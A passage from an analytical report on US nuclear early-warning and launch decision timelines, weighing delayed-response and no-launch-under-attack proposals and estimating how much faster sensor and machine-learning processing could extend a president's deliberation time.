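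Winnefeld tests the idea on four cases, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches immediately.

| The attack | The president's choice | Result today | With a delayed order available |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Does not launch | A close call | Still a close call; the president can cancel any delayed order |
| Real | Launches immediately | The United States retaliates | The president can still do this if certain |
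| Real | Does not launch, because of uncertainty | A disaster: no response has been ordered, and the president may die | A delayed response goes ahead even if the president dies |
| False | Launches despite uncertainty | A disaster: the missiles cannot be recalled | The president cancels the response before it begins |

The option would matter most in the two disasters, which both happen because a president has to make an irreversible choice before knowing whether the attack is real. Winnefeld says he watched many exercises and concluded that presidents would very probably be uncertain in those minutes.

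Under his proposal, the president would still have to give the delayed order before an attack could kill the president or cut communications links. But the president would no longer need to be sure the attack was real when giving the order, because within about half an hour it would be clear whether warheads had exploded. Faster assessment would be less useful to a president who could wait for that evidence.

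Winnefeld answers two objections. The first is that bombers already provide a response the president can recall. He replies that they are only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact. The second is that nobody would need silo missiles if the response were delayed, because a first strike would probably destroy them. He would keep silo missiles for immediate launch and as insurance against a technical failure in the other weapons. He also wants adversaries to know about the option, so that they don't expect confusion in Washington to prevent retaliation.

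The most serious objection is that cancelling the order depends on communications. Winnefeld says the option could go wrong only if a president acted on a false warning and then either the whole command system was lost in peacetime or the president was incapacitated with no successor available. He considers the odds minuscule. That would be true if these events were unrelated, but a cyberattack might both create the false warning and cut the communications.

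A small but real attack might also lead to an excessive response. Suppose a president ordered a large delayed response to what looked like a massive attack, but only a few warheads arrived and one killed the president. Unless a successor could reach the forces in time, they would carry out a response far out of proportion to the attack. Winnefeld says that even a small strike could threaten the command system, but his list of risks does not include this case.

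### Dropping launch under attack

Others would remove the option to launch promptly. In the Congressional Research Service's (2018) summary of their reasoning, a president who could not launch within the half hour would necessarily have time to wait for better information. The same report notes that a massive response within thirty minutes was never the only choice, even during the Cold War. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out that current policy already lets a president "ride out" an attack. On paper, then, ending launch under attack would remove an option that no president has to use.

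Critics reply that an option can create pressure even if nobody is obliged to use it. In 2007, Blair described the American and Russian procedures as "going to war by checklist", with officials following a prepared script that left little room for error. Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, shared Blair's concern about how commanders would perform under such strain, but was less sure that "hair trigger" was a helpful phrase.

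*Prove It Before You Use It*, by a US Navy officer and three researchers (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), is the most developed recent version of this argument. It proposes replacing launch under attack with Winnefeld's delayed order, whereas Winnefeld would offer both. The article opens with a fictional sergeant at a warning station in 2028. His new machine-learning software reports an incoming missile but no longer lets him inspect the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report it.

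Falcone and colleagues argue that launch under attack has lost its original purpose of saving the silo missiles. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike. Like William Odom, they add that many Russian silos would be empty once Russia had launched its attack.

They also think the option has become more dangerous. Hackers could hide real missiles from the warning system or insert false ones, and a terrorist group might fake an attack this way to start a war between two nuclear powers. A president who knows prompt launch is available will feel pressure to act on a high-confidence warning, because doing nothing would also have serious consequences. If the president could wait for other sensors to confirm the attack, or for a warhead to land, a fabricated signal would be less likely to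 cause a launch.

They admit that an adversary might send a convincing false signal through several systems, wait for the president to order a delayed response, and then disrupt communications so that the president could not cancel it. They reply that the delay would leave time to find another channel, and that more channels would be available because no real attack had damaged them. This is reasonable if the disruption lasts minutes, but less reassuring if the adversary has prepared to block the alternatives as well. The proposal's safety probably depends on how well the most resilient link between the president and the submarines withstands disruption.

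Supporters of launch under attack reply, as IDA does, that deterrence would suffer. Some deterrence might be lost, but probably not enough to make a first strike attractive, because the submarines could still retaliate. Chambers and colleagues themselves say Russia could not disarm the United States without a dramatic improvement in its ability to find the submarines.

In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) questions whether any hostile leader would gamble on a surprise attack in peacetime. He thinks policymakers should compare the risk of such an attack with the risk that forces ready for immediate launch will be used by mistake, and he criticizes the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review for not attempting this. He also worries that crews who train intensively for a surprise attack may become too inclined to launch.

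Eliminating the silo missiles would go further, because there would be none to launch before an attack destroyed them. Defenders of the missiles say that eliminating them would remove an important obstacle to attack. An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, notes that an enemy would have to use many warheads on the missile fields. It cites calculations that a hypothetical war with Russia would cause 75 million casualties with the missiles in place and 125 million without them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the missiles matter more than ever, because threats have grown while the American arsenal has become less varied and flexible. Neither argument requires launching the missiles on warning. The same NDU article says they are designed to withstand an attack and remain available for retaliation, which is also a reason for a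 president to wait.

### Where the critics disagree

The critics disagree about how many silo missiles would survive a first strike. Falcone and colleagues expect hundreds to survive, so they think prompt launch would save little. Winnefeld does not contest the prediction that a first strike would destroy most of them. If that prediction is correct, giving up prompt launch would mean losing a large part of the land-based force, though the submarines could still respond.

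Chambers and colleagues also interpret past false alarms differently from McDonnell. They are reassured that officials caught every one in time, including one in 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused the warning system to report a Soviet attack. McDonnell credits good judgment and luck, and mentions that the chip cost 46 cents. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this problem the "catch 22 of close calls", because the same event can be taken as evidence that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed, and the record alone cannot settle which.

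They also disagree on whether the option to launch promptly is itself the problem. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, argues that alert status matters less than how much time leaders have and how strongly they feel they must use their weapons quickly. Ford, a former US arms control official, thinks de-alerting reduces the risk of accidental nuclear war only by increasing the risk of deliberate nuclear attack. He would keep the missiles ready but invest in missile defence and in command systems that could survive an attack, so that waiting became a credible choice. IDA's position is similar, but Falcone and colleagues think a president who has the prompt option will feel pressed to use it however well the forces are protected.

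*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, treats time pressure as only one of several concerns about giving one person the power to launch. Another is that concentrating power this way conflicts with democratic values, and more time to decide would not resolve that conflict.

The value of faster assessment depends on which of these critics is right. If the prompt option remains, as IDA recommends, saving a minute might help a president decide whether to use it. If retaliation always waits for proof, the speed of the first assessment hardly affects the president's decision. Falcone and colleagues accept that machine learning could relieve some of the pressure of handling so much data, but the sergeant in their article gets his extra time from a change in policy. By the end, nobody will launch a missile on the basis of his first report,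 so he can report the warning and then keep checking it.

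## How much of the assessment step a machine can shorten

In Blair's schedule, the warning crews have three minutes for their first assessment, from the satellite's detection at minute one to their report at minute four. If the United States keeps the option of launching under attack, the value of faster software depends on how much of that time computation takes. No public account seems to divide the three minutes any further, but engineers and officials have described the satellites, the ground software and the missiles' flight in enough detail to separate the delay from sensor to assessment into six parts.

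| Part | What takes the time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the missile to show itself | The missile climbs above the clouds and moves far enough to be recognizable as a rocket | Physics |
| Transmission | Data travel from the satellite to the ground and on to the warning centres | Physics, but the delay is tiny |
| Signal processing | Software picks the hot plume out of the background | Computation |
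| Fusion | Software combines data from several satellites, and later from radars, into one track | Computation, once the data exist |
| Human review | Crews check the data and the sensors, and judge whether an attack is plausible | Procedure and judgment |
| Reporting | Crews state how confident they are and brief their commanders | Procedure |

Faster transmission would save almost no time. A radio signal takes about an eighth of a second to reach the ground from a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, and Blair describes the transfer to the warning centres as instant.

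### Waiting for the missile to climb

An infrared satellite cannot detect a missile at the moment it leaves its silo, as three members of an American Physical Society study group explained in Physics Today (2004). The warning satellites of that time, the Defense Support Program, worked at wavelengths that hid a rocket's plume until it was 10 kilometres up. Their designers chose those wavelengths to reduce clutter. The satellites then sampled the plume only once every ten seconds.

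To find out how early a defender could fire an interceptor at a missile, the group modelled a much better satellite, which could see down to the ground and scan once a second. Even this satellite could not detect the missile until it rose above any dense clouds, which the group assumed happened at about 7 kilometres. The bright spot it detected might still be a jet aircraft or a large fire. A missile's high horizontal speed distinguishes it from both, but measuring that speed takes more than one scan. In the group's simulations, the missile's rough heading became clear 45 seconds after launch for a fast-burning solid-fuel missile and after 65 seconds for a liquid-fuel one.

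Blair's one minute for detection is therefore already close to the physical limit. The group's full study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), left out operational delays in processing and transmitting data, so a real system would probably be somewhat slower than the simulated one.

The successor satellites, called the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), revisit each spot twice as often as the old ones and are three times as sensitive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* reports that SBIRS takes ten seconds to image the whole Earth, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled rate if the old satellites also took ten. The discrepancy of about five seconds doesn't matter much in a step that lasts three minutes. Software could perhaps save a few seconds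 by accepting a track after fewer scans, but it would have less data.

### The engine has to stop first

It takes longer to find out where a missile is going, because its destination depends on its speed and direction when the engine stops. The powered part of the flight, called the boost phase, is the only part with a plume to detect. Blair puts it at four to seven minutes. Barton and colleagues give shorter times, roughly three minutes for solid-fuel missiles and four for liquid-fuel ones, but they were modelling weapons that North Korea or Iran might build, so their figures may not match those for Russian missiles. The National Academies, in a study of missile defence, thought the time between detection and the end of boost was unlikely to exceed 250 seconds even for slow-burning missiles.

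The predicted impact point moves very quickly in the last seconds of the burn. Physics Today gives the example of a liquid-fuel missile fired from North Korea with a maximum burn of 240 seconds. If the engine stopped after 227 seconds, the warheads would fall short of Alaska and might land in Russia. With the remaining 13 seconds of thrust, the missile could fly about 12,000 kilometres, far enough to reach any part of the United States. A missile can also change course on the way up. In one simulation, a solid-fuel missile changed the angle of its flight path by about 20 degrees after 110 seconds and still kept at least 88 percent of its range, so no computer, however fast, could have predicted its landing point from the first 110 seconds of data.

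Software could save little time for crews who want to include a predicted impact point in their report. A missile that burns for 240 seconds stops accelerating at minute four, when the report is due. One that burns for 170 seconds, as the modelled solid-fuel missiles did, stops about 70 seconds before the report is due. If Blair's longer burn times are right for Russian missiles, crews may have to report before the engines stop.

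Crews may not need an impact point to recognize a large attack, though. The satellites show where each missile was launched, and hundreds of plumes rising from Russian silo fields at almost the same time would be hard to explain as anything else. A single launch is much more ambiguous. Barton and colleagues warn that in many cases a defence system could not tell an attacking missile from a rocket carrying a satellite into orbit, because their paths can be so similar. A massive attack is the case in which IDA expected serious pressure for a quick decision, and crews could in principle report one well before the engines stop, which supports the proponents' argument. In practice, this depends on how much crews are willing to report without knowing the targets.

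### Waiting for the radars

Radar cannot confirm a distant launch until the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon, because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth is curved. To detect a missile 200 kilometres up, a typical altitude near the end of its burn, the radar has to be within about 1,600 kilometres of the point beneath the missile. For a missile 1,000 kilometres up, that distance grows to about 3,400 kilometres. All of Russia's silo fields are more than 1,600 kilometres from the warning radars, so the radars cannot detect missiles launched from them until the missiles have coasted some way towards North America.

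Blair expects the radars to detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. The National Security Archive reports fifteen minutes' notice for the early 1960s, which means that the radars of that time detected a missile about halfway through its flight. Computers have become far faster since then, but radars detect missiles at most five minutes earlier.

Software might still save some time within those five minutes. Blair includes detecting the missiles, confirming the attack and updating the predicted targets in that period, but he does not say how much of it the crews spend waiting for more missiles to rise into view. If they spend some of it on analysis, faster software could finish that work sooner after the radar data arrived.

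How much time faster processing could save also depends heavily on when the rules allow an alert. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the American system does not trigger an alert until a threat has met the two-source rule. If that is literally true, processing satellite data faster would not bring the alert forward, because the alert would still have to wait for the second sensor. In Blair's account, however, the crews report to their commanders on satellite data alone, so faster processing could help them report earlier.

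Russian leaders would gain several minutes from satellites that could detect missile launches from submarines, far more than from quicker processing of their radar data. Postol (2022), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that radar would give them only seven or eight minutes' warning of such missiles, and that overall they have a quarter to a third of the warning time American leaders have. He concluded from the orbits of Russia's newest warning satellites that they still look towards the edge of the Earth and do not provide general global surveillance.

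China offers a different comparison, because its warning system is new. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that Chinese infrared satellites can "reportedly" detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then corroborate the alert. These times are close to Blair's one minute for detection and four for the first report. Saltini and colleagues note that China does not have to fit new technology into Cold War hardware. If outdated computers were the main reason the American assessment took three minutes, a newer system should be clearly faster, and this one doesn't seem to be. The comparison is only suggestive, since the Pentagon's figures are second-hand and a Chinese alert may contain less than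 an American crew's assessment.

### What the software already does

Much of the work that proponents want machines to do is work that machines do now. Spaceflight Now has published a description of how SBIRS turns a plume into a warning:

1. The satellite's sensors detect and track the hot exhaust.
2. Computers on board process the data and transmit them to ground terminals around the world, which forward them to a control station.
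3. Software at the control station fuses the data from several satellites and writes a launch report. It gives the type of missile, the place and time of launch, the direction of flight and the predicted point of impact.
4. Operators review the report and release it to the military commands and intelligence users who need it.

The warning centres also have their own software. According to Saltini and colleagues, an automated system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the sensor feeds and characterizes the threat. Other programs calculate each missile's trajectory and time to target as soon as the sensors report a launch. They also compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine. Human analysts come in only at the last step, to verify the results.

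The military has also replaced some of the older ground software. In 2020 it gave Raytheon a $197 million contract to build a new processing system, part of a programme called FORGE. The system is now operational and handles data from SBIRS and from civil and environmental sensors, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon missile warning data processing system declared operational*. It will also process data from the next generation of infrared satellites. Some of the gain from modern software may therefore already have been made, though nobody seems to have published how long a launch report took to produce before or after the change.

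Few such figures are available, so it is hard to say how much computing time could still be saved. These calculations are not demanding by modern standards, since a ballistic missile follows a predictable path once its engine stops. They probably take up only a small part of the three minutes. Most of the rest is probably spent waiting for the missile to finish its burn and letting the crews check the computers' results.

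Blair's three minutes is also a deadline for crews to report, not a measure of how fast the equipment runs. If crews got an answer after ten seconds instead of thirty, they might use the extra twenty to check it. To shorten the assessment step, Strategic Command and its partners would have to change the deadline or give crews enough confidence in the software to report sooner.

### What machine learning adds

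The existing programs mostly apply fixed rules, such as raising an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set threshold. Machine learning would instead find patterns in data from past launches and false alarms, which could make the software better at judging what a signal is. Early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, so machine learning may differ from present practice only in degree.

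*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes three uses. The most developed is software that Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was working on for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. A tool that reliably filtered out the harmless events crews assess almost every day would save them a lot of work. In a real attack, it would save time mainly by keeping irrelevant tracks off the screen while crews examined the real ones.

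Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This would improve on what the warning system already does, since SBIRS can identify a missile's type, according to CSIS. Better matching might make crews more confident in their first report, and could matter most for a single launch, where a space rocket and a weapon are easy to confuse. But before the end of the burn, a match still couldn't show where the missile was going.

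The third use, detecting sensor malfunctions, is probably the best candidate for saving human time, though Agahi does not report a test of it. A program could detect a malfunction by comparing a sensor's behavior with its normal pattern. Part of the human review is ruling out equipment failures, such as the faulty chip of 1980, and this may mean contacting the people who run the sensor. If software could monitor the sensors continuously and show the crew at once that one was working properly, people would no longer have to make that check during those three minutes.

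Agahi also points out that deciding whether a detected launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation that software may lack. Crews would still have to make that judgment, however quickly the data reached them. If they kept up to date with events, they could make part of it in advance, and the judgment might then add only seconds.

Saltini and colleagues expect more from AI, which they think will speed up the confirmation of threats, reduce false positives and help distinguish warheads from decoys. They consider it highly likely that the United States has already begun to integrate advanced AI into its nuclear command system, but acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they had to infer where AI might be in use. Like Agahi, they don't estimate how much time AI would save.

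### A requirement of five seconds

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, has set the clearest public target for the speed of such software in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The unit wants AI-based software that would combine satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, live video, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. The software should display data within five seconds of their arrival, and preferably within two. Companies gain an advantage if their software can stay below two seconds when data arrive in bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, far above the usual 20 to 30 megabytes.

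The software would issue alerts with confidence scores and show the reasoning and data sources behind them. It would also have to separate objects that are close together, even when the data are poor, which the unit says is difficult with existing tools. This problem arises when a missile releases several warheads along with decoys, so solving it could give a better count of what is coming. The missile releases its warheads only after the boost phase, so the count would come too late for the crews' first report, but it could improve later updates.

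The five seconds cover only a small part of the latency. They begin when the data arrive, after the missile has climbed into view and the satellite has detected it, and they end when the result appears on a screen, before anyone has reviewed it. If the present software takes thirty seconds to do the same job, meeting the requirement would save 25 seconds, or 28 at the preferred speed. If it already takes five seconds, the new software would save at most three. The unit will favour companies that can show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, but it does not say how fast those systems are.

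The tool is also probably not meant for nuclear warning. The unit describes its subject as "space and missile threats" and does not mention nuclear forces or the president. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discusses the project in relation to missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which targets justify using scarce interceptors. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Wants AI System to Understand and Predict Space Threats* treats it as a tool for space threats. Agahi cites the project in her discussion of nuclear early warning, but no public evidence connects the two.

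A connection could come later, because the software must exchange data with existing command systems, and the same satellites serve both missile defence and nuclear warning. The unit also allows a follow-on production contract without another competition if the prototype succeeds. No contract award appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so there is no product whose speed can be compared with the requirement.

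### Cruise missiles and gliders

Better fusion of sensor data could gain more time against weapons that current sensors struggle to detect. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis of Chinese military writing, note that cruise missiles and bombers have weak infrared signatures compared with a ballistic missile's plume. They also fly low, below the horizon of most radars. For these weapons, most of the delay comes before anyone knows there is something to assess.

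Software can sometimes extract a detection from data that look like noise. A faint spot in a single scan may mean nothing, but it is more likely to be real if it reappears in successive scans, fainter or brighter, each time where a moving object would be. Richter and Tom cite a 2021 Chinese study that combined several scans to reduce false alarms. Fusion can similarly combine data from different sensors when none provides enough evidence on its own. A typical cruise missile flies about 15 kilometres a minute, so detecting one 150 kilometres farther out would bring the warning forward by ten minutes, far more than anyone could save on a ballistic missile.

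Fusing sensor data does not help if no sensor has detected the weapon, which Blair expects to happen with stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines. Combining scans also takes time, because the software has to wait for each new one. Richter and Tom add that merging data from different sensors into a single verdict can make it harder to tell whether two of them have independently confirmed an attack.

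A rocket carries a hypersonic glider up, so an infrared satellite can detect the launch in the usual way, but the glider then separates and manoeuvres towards its target. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Space Sensors and Missile Defense* (2023) explains that the destination and time of impact of such weapons are much harder to project from the boost phase, and that defenders have to track them throughout their flight. Software could help operators keep track of the glider by linking each satellite's observations to the next satellite's. It could also keep recalculating which targets remained within the glider's reach, but it could not predict a turn the glider had yet to make, so the list of possible targets might stay long until the final minutes.

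For both kinds of weapon, the Pentagon is looking for new sensors as well as new software. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for sensors that could track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and tell decoys from real threats, with a demonstration in orbit planned within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Bennet (2026), in *USSF Awards 2nd Task Order to Advance SB-AMTI Program*, reported that in August the Space Force awarded agreements worth $615 million for satellites that would track moving targets in the air, following an earlier order to SpaceX. If such satellites can follow cruise missiles as well as aircraft, they will also pick up much ordinary air traffic, and warning crews will need software to find the few tracks that could be threats.

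## How many minutes would reach the president?

Saving a minute in assessment gives the president an extra minute only if every later step starts a minute sooner. Blair's 2019 timeline gives a length for each step, so we can calculate how much of the time saved would reach the president. The calculations below are this report's own, using inputs from Blair and the other sources.

### The sum on Blair's figures

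The president's deliberation time is what remains of the missiles' flight after all the other steps:

deliberation = time to impact − detection − assessment − connecting − briefing − order and fly-out

"Connecting" means notifying the president and getting advisers on the line. "Order and fly-out" runs from the president's choice of an option to the departure of the last silo missile. In Blair's timeline the first warheads land 27 minutes after launch at the earliest, and the five steps take 1, 3, 5, 1 and 10 minutes:

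27 − 1 − 3 − 5 − 1 − 10 = 7 minutes

Decision time, which includes the briefing, is a minute longer. Eight minutes is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), which reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. In *Loose cannons*, a later article with much the same timeline, Blair (2020) puts the deliberation itself at roughly six minutes, a figure he also attributes to President Reagan.

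If software cut the assessment from three minutes to five seconds, the Defense Innovation Unit's limit for displaying new data, the president would gain 2 minutes 55 seconds and have 9 minutes 55 seconds to deliberate, about 42 percent more than before. A cut this large is unrealistic because the missiles take time to climb and the crews make their own checks, so this gain is an upper bound. Saving one minute would add 14 percent, and saving 25 seconds about 6 percent.

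Halving the five minutes spent connecting people would give the president two and a half more minutes, an increase of 36 percent. That is nearly as much as faster assessment could add at best, and it would require no change to the sensors or the software that reads them. If both improvements worked fully, the president would have 12 minutes 25 seconds.

Lewis estimates that the president has two to three minutes at best. Adding the same 2 minutes 55 seconds would roughly double that, to about five to six minutes. This is the most favourable calculation for the proponents, since the president could ask a few questions instead of doing little more than listening. But it assumes that Lewis's estimate includes a three-minute assessment that delays every later step. If he starts counting only after radar confirmation, reading the satellite data faster would leave his two to three minutes unchanged.

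### What the radars do to the gain

In Blair's timeline, the radars detect the missiles and the crews confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. The president has to decide by minute 17 for all the silo missiles to launch in time, which leaves two to seven minutes after confirmation. This calculation does not depend on how long the first assessment takes.

With a five-second assessment, the president's briefing would end at about minute 7 instead of minute 10. The extra time would all come before the radars had detected anything. The president could use it to learn the options or start moving to a safer place, and might then make better use of the minutes after confirmation. But a president who refused to launch on an unconfirmed warning would still have the same two to seven minutes to decide.

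Such a president would also lose little if the first assessment were slower. If the radars confirmed the attack at minute 15, the crews could take eight minutes over their first report, and officials could still connect and brief the president by then (1 + 8 + 5 + 1 = 15). Crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm in what Blair calls the two scariest false warnings. The launch procedure allowed them three minutes, and they were fired immediately.

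When two steps run side by side and both must finish before a third can start, shortening the quicker one saves no time. This could also apply to the calls to the president and the advisers. In Blair's timeline, officials start the calls only after the crews have reported medium or high confidence. If officials started at minute one, while the crews were still working, everyone could be on the line by minute six, and the president would gain three minutes without any new software. Faster assessment would then save no further time, because the calls would take longer than the assessment.

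One objection to early calls is that harmless events set off the satellites almost every day, too often to summon the secretary of defense for each one. Software that reliably discarded them might make early calls practical. Its accuracy would then give the president more time, even if the crews' first report came no sooner.

Analysis of the radar data is the only part of the assessment where greater speed could give the president more time after confirmation. If the radars detected the attack at minute 10 and a computer did the rest of the work instantly, the president would have seven minutes after confirmation instead of two. There would be no gain if the crews spent the whole period waiting for missiles to come into view.

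### A missile from a submarine

Submarines can fire from much closer than Russia's silo fields. Blair gives a flight of 10 to 15 minutes for their ballistic missiles in his 2020 article, and Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives 15 minutes for submarines deployed well forward. With a flight of 12 minutes, near the middle of that range, and the other steps unchanged, the sum is negative:

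12 − 1 − 3 − 5 − 1 − 10 = −8 minutes

Even if the president chose an option instantly, the last silo-based missile would launch eight minutes after the first warhead landed. A five-second assessment would reduce that gap to about five minutes, and also halving the time for connecting people would reduce it to about two and a half.

By Blair's figures, the steps other than deliberation take 20 minutes in total, or about 17 if assessment takes five seconds. Faster assessment could therefore make launch on warning newly possible only against missiles that fly for between 17 and 20 minutes. Land-based missiles from Russia take longer than that, and the submarine missiles take less. Blair also writes that flights as short as those of the submarine missiles would "foreclose a launch-on-warning option".

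Some silo missiles could survive even though the sum is negative, because it treats the first explosion anywhere in the United States as the deadline. The first submarine warheads might well hit Washington or the bomber bases, and silos are much harder to destroy. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that American and former Soviet submarine missiles flying a lower, quicker path than usual could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but would need a manoeuvrable warhead to destroy hardened targets. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) had judged that the Soviet Union would probably not use such paths, although it might move a few submarines closer. Both assessments are decades old, and Russian missiles may have improved since.

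An attacker might stop a launch without destroying the silos. In 1968, the Strategic Air Command worried that submarine missiles could strike the silo fields and keep American missiles from launching successfully, according to a command history published by the National Security Archive. The history suggested firing on warning as the best military answer. By the arithmetic above, this would have required a much shorter procedure than the one Blair describes.

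If Russia fired submarine missiles and land-based missiles at the same time, the warheads from its silos would still take at least 27 minutes to arrive. A launch order at minute 17 could save many of the American missiles, if someone with the authority to give it was still alive and able to send it. A president in Washington would have to decide before the explosion there at minute 12, two minutes after the end of the briefing. A five-second assessment would extend those two minutes to almost five. It would also alert the president sooner, which might improve the chance of escape.

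A president would have more time to decide if the order did not have to be carried out before impact. Under the delayed response that Winnefeld proposed in his article for the Carnegie Endowment, only the order would have to go out by then. That takes three minutes in Blair's timeline, compared with ten for the order and fly-out together. In the attack from Russian silos, the president would have 14 minutes to deliberate instead of seven, a gain more than twice as large as the fastest imaginable assessment would provide.

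For the 12-minute submarine missile, a delayed response would reduce the shortfall from eight minutes to one. Also cutting the assessment to five seconds would leave the president almost two minutes. Faster assessment might therefore matter most when combined with delayed response, a policy that critics of faster assessment prefer. But two minutes is very little time, and the calculation depends on advisers being reachable within five minutes.

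Brown and Lewis go further in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. They want the president to direct the military to plan on waiting days or longer before retaliating. Some forces would stay on alert, but the purpose of the alert submarines would be to give the president time to establish the size and origin of an attack.

### A nuclear strike in a regional war

The formula has no fixed starting value if an adversary uses a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. The president would have hours or days, and Chambers and colleagues expect no "clearly defined, specific time window". The president would still be under pressure to respond, because the adversary might be preparing further strikes or strengthening its position on the battlefield, and support for the war might be weakening among the American public and the allies. But none of these pressures sets a deadline as a missile's flight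 does.

Suppose, for illustration, that a president wanted to respond within six hours. Saving 2 minutes 55 seconds on missile warning would free less than 1 percent of that time. Cutting planning from a couple of hours to a couple of minutes, as in Cotton's hypothetical, would free 118 minutes, which is about a third of the six hours and about forty times the saving on warning.

The difference could grow if the president asked for changes. At two hours a round, planners could produce at most three sets of options in six hours, leaving no time to discuss the last one. At two minutes a round, the number of sets would be limited by how long the president and advisers needed to discuss them. The time saved might be smaller in practice, because planning also involves coordination between Strategic Command and the regional commands. Chambers and colleagues found the regional commands less prepared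 to plan operations that include nuclear weapons, and expected that adapting plans under time pressure would be a challenge. Even if software produced an option in two minutes, the staffs might still need an hour to agree on it.

In an intermediate case, the United States considers destroying an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary can use them. Chambers and colleagues think the available time might then be anything from minutes to hours. One of their examples is intelligence that North Korea is about to move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons to places where they would be harder to find. The time for a decision begins when analysts notice the preparations and ends when the launchers disperse, so noticing the preparations an hour earlier would add an hour. Combining intelligence faster could be very valuable in this case. But leaders would be using the extra time to decide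 whether to attack first, which is not what most advocates of longer decision time have in mind.

### The scenarios compared

The table uses Blair's figures for every step and an assumed 12-minute flight for the submarine missile. The gains shown are the largest that a five-second assessment of satellite data could produce.

| Scenario | Deliberation time now | Largest gain | What limits the president's time |
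|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles; president will act on satellite data | 7 minutes | 2 min 55 s | Connecting people; order and fly-out |
| Land-based missiles; president waits for radar | 2 to 7 minutes after confirmation | None | Radar confirmation |
| Submarine missile; silo missiles must leave before the first impact | None (8 minutes short) | None (still about 5 minutes short) | Flight time |
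| Submarine missile; delayed response | None (1 minute short) | 1 min 55 s | Flight time; connecting people |
| Stealthy cruise missile that no sensor detects | None | None | Detection |
| Nuclear strike in a regional war | Hours or days | A few minutes, with little effect | Preparing and agreeing on options |

### How much the inputs matter

The formula only adds and subtracts, so a one-minute error in any step changes the president's time by one minute. Several of the inputs are uncertain by more than a minute.

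The time for the order and fly-out makes the biggest difference. Blair allowed ten minutes for it in 2019, but his 2018 article said that up to 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order. The National Security Archive cites a 1975 RAND report in which Minuteman missiles reached high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. Brown and Lewis put the launch process for land-based missiles at two minutes, though this may not include sending the order.

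| Input changed | Deliberation time now | With a five-second assessment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Blair, 2019) | 7 min | 9 min 55 s | 42% |
| First impact at minute 30, not 27 | 10 min | 12 min 55 s | 29% |
| Order and fly-out takes 7 minutes | 10 min | 12 min 55 s | 29% |
| Order and fly-out takes 5 minutes | 12 min | 14 min 55 s | 24% |
| First assessment takes 8 minutes | 2 min | 9 min 55 s | Almost fivefold |
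| Lewis's lower estimate | 2 min | 4 min 55 s | 146% |
| Lewis's upper estimate | 3 min | 5 min 55 s | 97% |

If the order and fly-out take five minutes, the president has 12 minutes. Brown and Lewis quote the same figure, from a 2012 report by the disarmament group Global Zero, as the most a president could expect. Lewis has therefore published estimates of both 12 minutes and two to three minutes. Those estimates differ by about three times the largest possible gain from faster assessment, so outsiders cannot say with any confidence whether that gain would modestly increase the president's time or double it.

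Software could save the most time in the eight-minute row. If crews spent eight minutes assessing an ambiguous warning, they would use up most of the president's time, and a tool that resolved the warning quickly could restore almost eight minutes. But the tool would have to resolve the kind of warning that people find hardest to judge. If it sped up only the clear cases, it could save no more than the three minutes that crews usually take.

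The submarine result is also uncertain because it depends on the time assumed for the order and fly-out. If they take only five minutes, the shortfall for a 12-minute flight falls from eight minutes to three, and a five-second assessment would nearly eliminate it. For a 15-minute flight, the president would have almost three minutes instead of none. Launching before the first impact would then be just possible, but only if every adviser were on the line within five minutes and there were no doubt about the warning.

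## Gathering the advisers and judging the warning

Blair's schedule allows five minutes for notifying the president and connecting the advisers, the longest step before the president's briefing. If the warning crews also spend most of their three minutes checking and judging, human work takes up to eight of the nine minutes before the briefing. Critics who say that conferencing and human judgment take more time than sensing are therefore right about the satellites, but not about the radars, which detect the missiles only after the president has joined the call.

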